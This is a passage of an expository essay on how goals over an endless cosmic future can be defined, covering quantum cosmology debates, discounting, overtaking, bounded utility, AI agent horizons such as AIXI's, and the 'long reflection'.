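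To reconcile this with everyday experience, Harlow and colleagues propose a special rule for observers. An observer's contact with its surroundings leaves it with definite records, and the rule copies these records to a system outside the universe. An observer with entropy S can then describe its experiences using about e^S states, with errors of only about e^(−S), or about e^(−10^24) for a human.

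*A no-go theorem for large N closed universes* (2025) objects that the proposal departs significantly from quantum mechanics. Harlow calls it "still rather speculative" and mentions two alternatives: the arguments for a single state may be wrong, or we may not live in a closed universe, though it would be surprising if we could learn that from local observations.

*Towards a holographic description of closed universes* (2025) disputes each of these arguments. It points out that physicists understand the sum over shapes well only in simple models, and it suggests that ordinary physics should remain accurate in a closed universe if gravity is weak enough. The first objection is serious because the argument from overlaps depends on extending the sum to realistic universes.

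Other physicists accept the single state but think it describes only the view from outside. According to *The Baby Universe is Fine and the CFT Knows It* (2025), the single state means that an external observer can't tell one closed universe from another. Zhao (2026), in *It from Bit*, argues that observers inside de Sitter space can still have ordinary quantum mechanics with finitely many states, without any special rule. Zhao demonstrates this in a one-dimensional toy universe and acknowledges that the sum over shapes may not be well defined in higher dimensions.

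The various rules for observers lead to similar mathematics, but *The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity* (2026) says that what an observer fundamentally is remains "up in the air". The number of states can also depend on how one defines the overlaps between them. *Boundary conditions and Hilbert spaces in no-roll quantum cosmology* finds either one state or two in a simplified model of an inflating universe, depending on that definition.

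*Helping observers in closed universes reach their full potential* (2025) examines two observers under the proposed rules. The first observer's measurement fits a world without a particular closed universe, while the second observer lives in that universe and has to include it. If the rules are right, the total for a goal that adds up all lives may include that universe's inhabitants in one observer's description but not in the other's.

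### Approximate facts and where they fail

Most goals don't depend on how these debates turn out, because they concern approximate facts that any successful theory must reproduce. Harlow notes that ordinary quantum field theory, which treats spacetime as a fixed background, can describe every phenomenon observed so far that doesn't involve gravity. Any acceptable theory of quantum gravity must therefore agree with it in those cases.

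A new theory usually shows how to translate the old terms. Quantum mechanics changed how physicists describe atoms, but they can still define temperature, so de Blanc's agent could keep regulating the temperature of its region. A promise to visit someone next year would be just as clear if years turned out to be approximate. This defence doesn't work for goals about souls, because no successful prediction ever depended on souls.

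It also covers only the conditions in which the approximations hold. An error of e^(−10^24) is far too small to matter in anyone's life, but Boltzmann brains appear at an even smaller rate, about e^(−10^66). If Harlow and colleagues are right about the size of the errors, a description accurate enough for every human purpose may not settle whether such brains ever appear. An observer would need about 10^42 times the entropy of a human to reach the accuracy that would settle it.

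Witten points out that the concept of life stops being a good approximation in the far future of de Sitter space, where Dyson's strategy of endless slowing and cooling fails. We can ignore what happens after that if only evolved life counts toward the goal, but not if chance fluctuations count too.

Present acts may even have almost no effect on later events. When the theory allows whole universes to disappear and appear, Harlow finds that de Sitter space gets from one state to another mainly by the universe vanishing and a new one arising by fluctuation. The starting state then hardly affects later observations, and starting states that look quite different are almost the same. If that is right, a goal defined over these states would barely distinguish one act from another.

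Harlow suggests that physicists could discard such cases because they conflict with experience. They could also define quantities relative to an observer, which recovers the usual predictions for local experiments. Either approach would preserve goals about our surroundings, but neither provides a total for all time. De Blanc's method can't provide one either, because it matches states by how they respond to actions and what an agent would observe. For periods when nobody acts or observes, many translations may fit equally well, as they do for the lamp when the agent's observations carry no information.

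## Ways of restricting the goal so that it is defined

If physics gives no total for all time, an agent can restrict its goal so that a total exists or isn't needed. Many of the methods for doing this come from economists who wanted to compare endless sequences of generations, and they give different answers even in simple cases. Suppose option X yields 1 unit of value per century from now on, while option Y yields nothing for 1,000 centuries and then 2 units per century. Both totals are infinite. If the value locations are centuries, the sum of the differences between Y and X makes Y infinitely better, because Y falls 1,000 units behind and then gains 1 unit per century forever. If the locations are people, and different people would exist under X and Y, the sum of differences gives no ranking.

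### Discounting later value

Exponential discounting gives value at time t a weight of e^(−δt), where δ is the discount rate:

V = ∫ v(t) e^(−δt) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

If v(t) never exceeds M, then V can't exceed M/δ. With a discount rate δ of 0.1 per cent a century, X is worth 1,000 and Y is worth 2 × 1,000 × e^(−1), or about 736, so X is better. Y is better if the discount rate is below about 0.069 per cent a century.

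In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) called discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He still worked out its effects and noted that only a constant rate lets successive generations share the same preferences. If people discounted the next fifty years more steeply than later ones, those alive in 1928 would compare 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while those alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one.

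Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple postulates about an endless future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of plans. A later version of his theorem has five postulates, which Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, explains:

- **Continuity.** A change that is tiny for every generation can't drastically alter a plan's place in the ranking.
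- **Sensitivity.** A change that affects only the first generation sometimes matters.
- **Independence.** The ranking of what happens to the first generation, to the first two, or to all the later ones doesn't depend on how the others fare.
- **Stationarity.** If two plans start in the same way, removing the first generation from both and moving the rest forward leaves their ranking unchanged.
- **Monotonicity.** A plan that is at least as good for every generation is at least as good overall.

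Any complete ranking that satisfies all five follows the formula

D = (1 − α)[u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + …],

where x₁, x₂ and so on are what each generation consumes, u turns consumption into value, and α lies between 0 and 1.

A simple case shows how continuity conflicts with equal weights. One plan gives the first generation 1 unit and everyone else nothing. Another gives the first generation nothing and each later generation ε. With equal weights, the second plan is worse if ε is zero but infinitely better if ε is even slightly above zero, and continuity forbids that jump. Discounting avoids the jump because, when each generation's weight is α times the previous one's, the second plan is better only if ε exceeds (1 − α)/α, which is 0.001 at a discount rate of 0.1 per cent per generation.

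Koopmans preferred to treat generations equally but thought this was mathematically impossible. In his Nobel lecture, which Lauwers quotes, he called the loss to distant generations "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Someone who disagrees can keep equal treatment and reject continuity instead. That may be reasonable for an agent that cares about an endless future, since it has to accept that a tiny benefit repeated forever can outweigh any finite cost.

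The postulates don't determine the discount rate, and the choice of rate greatly affects valuations over long periods. According to figures that Lauwers cites, at a rate of 1.4 per cent a year, a dollar invested today must return $16 after 200 years to be worthwhile. At 2.7 per cent, it must return $206. After 1,000 years, the required return is about $1.1 million at the lower rate and $372 billion at the higher one.

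Even a very low rate eventually neglects the future. In an example from Lauwers, generations that use a forest sparingly get 0.25 units each for ever. Alternatively, n generations can limit themselves to 0.1 while the forest grows, and the next n can take 1 each, which destroys the forest and leaves everyone afterwards with nothing. If y stands for α^n, the second plan has a discounted value of

0.1 + 0.9y − y².

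This reaches 0.3025 when y is 0.45, which is more than the 0.25 from sparing use. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent per generation, the best n is about 800. Lowering the rate raises the best n, so the forest lasts longer, but the discounter still destroys it.

Discounting also fails to give a finite total if value grows at least as fast as the weights shrink. If value is proportional to the volume of space under a cosmological constant, it grows by less than two millionths of a per cent a century, so even a very low discount rate can offset the growth. But in eternal inflation, the number of new universes may grow so fast that a discount rate high enough to offset it would give practically no weight to what happens a second from now.

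### Extinction risk and end dates

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that the date at which people live can't affect the value of their happiness. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) notes, he made an exception for uncertainty about whether they will exist at all. An impartial agent can therefore weight value at time t by S(t), the chance that civilisation survives until then:

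V = ∫ v(t) S(t) dt.

With a constant hazard h, S(t) is e^(−ht), so the arithmetic is the same with h in place of δ. The choice between X and Y then depends on the actual risk of extinction and not on how much anyone cares about the future. The economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year in his 2007 review of climate change. If that were the yearly risk of extinction for ever, X would be worth 10 units and Y less than 10^(−42). If vacuum decay were the only hazard, the risk on the Standard Model's central estimate would be so small that Y would be nearly twice as good as X.

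An agent that is unsure of the hazard should average over the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, rather than use only the most likely one. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident that the hazard is 0.1 per cent a century and 10 per cent confident that it is 0.01 per cent. Under the higher hazard, X and Y are worth 1,000 and 736. Under the lower one, they are worth 10,000 and about 18,100. The expected values are 1,900 and about 2,470, so Y is better even though X would be better under the hazard the agent thinks far more likely. Safe futures dominate the average because they last longest, and if the agent gives any positive probability to a future with no hazard, the expected total is infinite again.

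An agent's own choices can also change the hazard. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that, at each step, can take a safe reward of 1 or try for a reward of 2 with an even chance that everything ends. If the first step counts for 1/2 and each later step counts half as much as the one before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Using a fixed discount rate to represent the hazard would treat it as something the agent can't reduce.

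A fixed end date T gives every moment up to T equal weight and ignores everything later:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, with t running from 0 to T.

With an end date T of 1,500 centuries, X scores 1,500 and Y scores 1,000. With any end date beyond 2,000 centuries, Y scores higher. The total is finite if the value in each century is finite, but nothing in the goal stops the agent from using up every resource just before T. Similarly, in Ramsey's calculation for a single long life, the person saves at first and later runs the savings down to whatever he wants to leave his heirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that deciding how much a whole civilisation leaves at T requires a view of what happens after T, which brings back the future that the end date was supposed to exclude.

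### Averages and overtaking

An agent that wants neither an end date nor a discount rate can compare long-run averages:

A = the limit of (1/T) ∫ v(t) dt, with t running from 0 to T, as T grows without limit.

The average is 1 for X and 2 for Y, so Y is better. Y would still be better if its first 1,000 centuries were full of misery, because no finite period affects an average over infinite time. For the same reason, every future in which value eventually stops has an average of zero. If only evolved life counts and computation runs out under a cosmological constant, a civilisation that flourishes for a trillion years scores the same as one that dies out tomorrow.

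The average may never settle. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives the example of one good day, two worthless ones, four good ones, eight worthless ones and so on, for which the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The paper also compares the average with the discounted value of the future as seen from later and later dates, and proves that if both settle, they settle on the same number, whatever the discount weights. An agent that discounts can therefore do as well in the long run as one that maximises the average, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that either one settles.

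The *overtaking criterion*, which Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker introduced in 1965, compares running totals instead. One future is better than another if there is some date after which its total so far is never behind:

∫ v₁(s) ds ≥ ∫ v₂(s) ds, with s running from 0 to t, for every t after some date T.

Y catches up with X after 2,000 centuries and stays ahead, so Y is better under this rule. Unlike with an average, a single extra good day counts toward the ranking, and the rule agrees with ordinary addition when the totals are finite. It is essentially an expanding-region rule applied only to time. It gives no ranking when two sequences keep overtaking each other, as Hutter's sequence and a steady 1/2 a day do. Like other rules of this kind, it depends on the order of events, so the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … ranks above 0, 1, 0, 1, ….

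Ramsey avoided infinite totals in another way. He assumed that well-being has a highest attainable rate, which he called Bliss, and minimised the total shortfall from it:

∫ (B − v(t)) dt.

If B is 2 units per century, Y falls short by 2,000 units in total and X by an infinite amount. The method works only if some available future approaches Bliss quickly enough for its shortfall to be finite. It also requires the present generation to save a great deal. On Ramsey's illustrative figures, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300.

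### Limiting utility, region or probability

Bounded utility puts a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. For a total V that is never negative, one such function is

W = V/(V + c),

which rises from 0 towards 1 as V increases and equals 1/2 when V is c. An infinite total counts as 1. Tiny probabilities of infinite value then can't swamp everything else. If c is 10^87 lives, a certain 10^87 lives scores 1/2, while a 10^(−100) chance of infinitely many lives adds at most 10^(−100).

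The ceiling also makes an agent indifferent between outcomes that seem very different. X and Y both have infinite totals, so they tie at 1. If c is 10 billion lives, a trillion lives already score 0.99, so the agent would prefer a certain trillion to a 98 per cent chance of 10^87. The value of a local act also depends on how many distant lives exist. Suppose the universe is equally likely to contain almost nobody else or 10^20 other happy people. With the same c, an act that saves one life only if the universe is nearly empty is better than an act that saves a billion only if the 10^20 others exist. If infinitely many good lives already exist somewhere, the total is already at the ceiling, so all acts tie.

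Counting only the region the agent can affect removes those distant lives. This changes nothing for a goal that uses the sum of differences, provided acts have only ordinary causal effects. It does matter for an agent that cares about averages or treats its choices as evidence of what distant copies do. The restriction also gives agents in different galaxies different goals. It doesn't help with X and Y, because both lie in the agent's future and go on for ever.

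A narrower restriction is to count only the people who will exist whatever the agent does. That probably leaves finitely many people, but it excludes nearly everyone in the far future, since present choices help determine who is born. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention this view and several other ways to give up risk-neutral total value, including discounting, but think they all have worse drawbacks than extending total value to infinite worlds.

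Another way is to ignore tiny probabilities, which the philosopher Bradley Monton has defended. The agent removes every outcome with a probability below some threshold and calculates the expected value of the rest. This could exclude baby universes and computers that finish infinitely many steps in a finite time. But the result depends on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. In a lottery with a million tickets and a threshold of one in 100,000, an agent that treats each ticket's win as a separate outcome ignores every possible result, though one of them is certain to happen. Grouping the tickets avoids this, but then the agent needs some basis for choosing the groups. The threshold also creates a new instability. If the probability of an endless future is very close to the threshold, a tiny change in credence determines whether that future dominates the choice or is ignored.

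Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that discounting over time doesn't help with infinite space, because if infinitely many people are alive at the same moment, their total is infinite before any discounting starts. One could also discount by distance, but that requires a centre, presumably the agent. Combining restrictions works better, with the agent counting only the region it can affect and using discounting or overtaking to deal with endless time. At any date, that region is finite because light from the agent can have travelled only a finite distance.

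| Restriction | X or Y | Handles endless time | Handles infinite space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting at 0.1% a century | X, by 1,000 to 736 | if value grows more slowly than the rate | no |
| Extinction risk only | X if the hazard is above 0.069% a century | if the hazard certainly never vanishes | no |
| End date at 1,500 centuries | X, by 1,500 to 1,000 | yes | no |
| Long-run average | Y, by 2 to 1 | if the average settles | no |
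| Overtaking | Y, after 2,000 centuries | if the lead settles | no |
| Bounded utility | tie | yes, but infinite totals tie | yes, but infinite totals tie |
| Affectable region only | no help | no | yes, at any given date |
| Ignoring tiny probabilities | no help | only if endless futures are unlikely enough | only if infinite space is unlikely enough |

### Rankings without a best option

Even a complete ranking may have no best option. Suppose a civilisation saves for n years, producing nothing of value, and then produces n units a year for ever. Saving for one more year loses n units at first but adds one unit in every later year, so the overtaking criterion always ranks n + 1 years above n, and no stopping date is best. A civilisation that always chose to save for another year would never produce anything, which is the worst result.

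The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem, which it attributes to the mathematician David Gale. A cake that never spoils has to feed infinitely many generations. If an extra slice matters less to people who already have more, it is always an improvement to move some cake from a generation with more to one with less. Only equal shares can't be improved this way, but dividing one cake equally among infinitely many generations leaves each with nothing.

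Discounting usually restores a best option, but it can lie close to the edge. In a simple economy where savings earn 5 per cent a year and doubling anyone's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, the best share of income to save is

1 − δ/0.05.

The best share to save is 40 per cent at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year and 98 per cent at Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent. As the discount rate approaches zero, the best share approaches 100 per cent, but saving 100 per cent would mean that nobody ever consumes anything.

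A civilisation that has brought all its matter to one temperature and is waiting for a colder background before computing can face the same problem because of the physics of computation. Under a cosmological constant, the background practically stops cooling, so there is little reason to wait beyond a certain point. If dark energy fades away completely, the background keeps cooling for ever. If the civilisation could also store its energy without loss, every date for starting to compute would be worse than some later one.

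Bounding utility doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. The reward never exceeds 1, but pressing one step later is always better, and never pressing yields nothing. They show that a best policy exists if utility is *continuous*, meaning that events far enough in the future can change it only by an arbitrarily small amount. Discounted rewards within fixed limits meet this condition. The button example fails it because, however long the agent has waited, a press can still raise its utility from 0 to almost 1. A goal that gives equal weight to every century of an endless future generally fails it too.

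### Horizons for artificial agents

Reinforcement learning defines an artificial agent's goal as the sum of the rewards it receives at each step. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, an infinite sum of rewards may have no finite value, so researchers usually discount later rewards by giving them less weight. The paper defines an agent's *effective horizon* as the time that contains all but a small fraction of the total weight. If the weight decreases by 0.1 per cent per step, the first 4,600 or so steps contain 99 per cent of the total. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) instead gives its agents a fixed lifetime, and they don't care what happens after it ends.

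In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI, his model of an idealised agent. A fixed lifetime works if someone knows how long the agent will run. Exponential discounting doesn't require this knowledge, but it introduces its own arbitrary time scale. Letting the lifetime grow without limit can be disastrous. Hutter imagines an agent that can take s² days of holiday after working s consecutive days, and gets one unit of reward for each day off. With a lifetime of 110 days, it does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. The best period of work grows with the lifetime, so an agent with an infinite lifetime works for ever without a day off.

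Hutter was unsure whether the choice matters much if the horizon is long and simple to describe, such as 2^(2^16) steps, which is more than 10^19,000. If each step were a year, this horizon would far exceed the estimated lifetime of the vacuum but end long before the first Boltzmann brain appeared. For a goal about the cosmic future, such an end date would exclude recurrences but include practically everything that evolved life could do under a cosmological constant.

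Another choice is to let the horizon grow with the agent's age. If step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the steps from k onwards have a combined weight of 1/k, and half of that weight falls within the next k steps. Hutter finds this appealing because people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived. But the weights depend on when one starts counting. For an agent that is k centuries old, X is worth 1/k and Y is worth 2/(k + 1,000), so Y is better only if the agent is more than 1,000 centuries old. A civilisation would therefore choose X if it counted from the start of farming and Y if it counted from the Big Bang.

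Hutter favoured giving step k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs k. The total weight is finite, and simple numbers such as a googol get far more weight than typical numbers of similar size. The effective horizon grows faster than any computable function, which makes the agent extremely farsighted. However, a person born in a year with a simple number would count for more than someone born a year later.

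Some ways of discounting make an agent change its plans even when it learns nothing new. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, proved exactly when an agent can avoid such reversals. At any later time, the weights it gives the remaining steps must be proportional to the weights it gave those same steps at the start. A fixed end date meets this condition. If the weights depend only on how far ahead something is, exponential discounting is the only method that does.

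An agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead breaks the rule. In one of their examples, an agent can collect a reward at any time, and the reward grows slowly towards 1 as the agent waits. With a horizon of two steps, the agent always plans to collect at the next step, because the reward will be slightly larger then. It makes the same plan at every step, so it never collects anything. An agent that discounts exponentially at 0.1 per cent per step waits for about 30 steps and then takes the reward.

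The two ways of interpreting AIXI's incomplete hypotheses, as death or as ignorance, can also lead to different choices. An agent that expects death counts only the rewards received before a hypothesis stops making predictions. An agent that assumes ignorance can, in Wyeth and Hutter's method, plan for the worst continuation the hypothesis allows. The two approaches agree when the worst possible reward is zero, because both then add nothing for the remaining future. They differ when rewards can be negative. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a hypothesis stops making predictions, and that the remaining future could then be worth anything from −100 to 100. Interpreting this as death adds 0 to the expected value, while planning for the worst case adds −10.

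A goal over the cosmic future must also include some value for what lies beyond the reach of known physics. Assuming that nothing happens there would favour risky acts more than assuming the worst would. Wyeth and Hutter caution that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

### Leaving the final goal open

People could also postpone choosing among these restrictions. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophes that would destroy its future, then hold a "long reflection" on which future would be best, and only then pursue it. William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for a world that keeps many options open and lets moral views improve through debate, so that no single set of values becomes permanent too early. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, galaxies pass out of reach so slowly that even a very long reflection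 would lose only a small share of them.

But deciding when to stop reflecting requires a goal too. Suppose that after n centuries of reflection the chance of choosing the wrong goal is 1/n, that a wrong choice loses everything, and that each century of delay loses one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies. The expected loss is then roughly

1/n + n/50,000,000,

which is lowest after about 7,100 centuries. If each century of waiting instead carried a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, the best time to stop would be after about 32 centuries. If dark energy fades away and waiting costs nothing, no stopping date is best. These calculations measure the cost of delay in galaxies or in chances of survival, so they already assume part of an answer to what matters. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would count the costs differently.

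Preserving options also requires judging which options are worth preserving. Settling a galaxy makes some futures possible and rules out others, such as leaving it untouched. Counting possible futures can't replace this judgement, because the count depends on how finely one divides them.

Defenders of postponement can reply that people needn't agree on a final goal to agree on the next step. Many of the goals people might eventually choose require civilisation to survive and avoid irreversible mistakes. That supports waiting now but doesn't determine when to stop, because those goals may be best served by different dates. A civilisation could fix a date in advance or decide by vote, although either rule could end the reflection too early or too late. If it reconsidered every century and always saw a small gain from another century of thought, it could always plan to act next time, like Lattimore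 and Hutter's agent with the two-step horizon.
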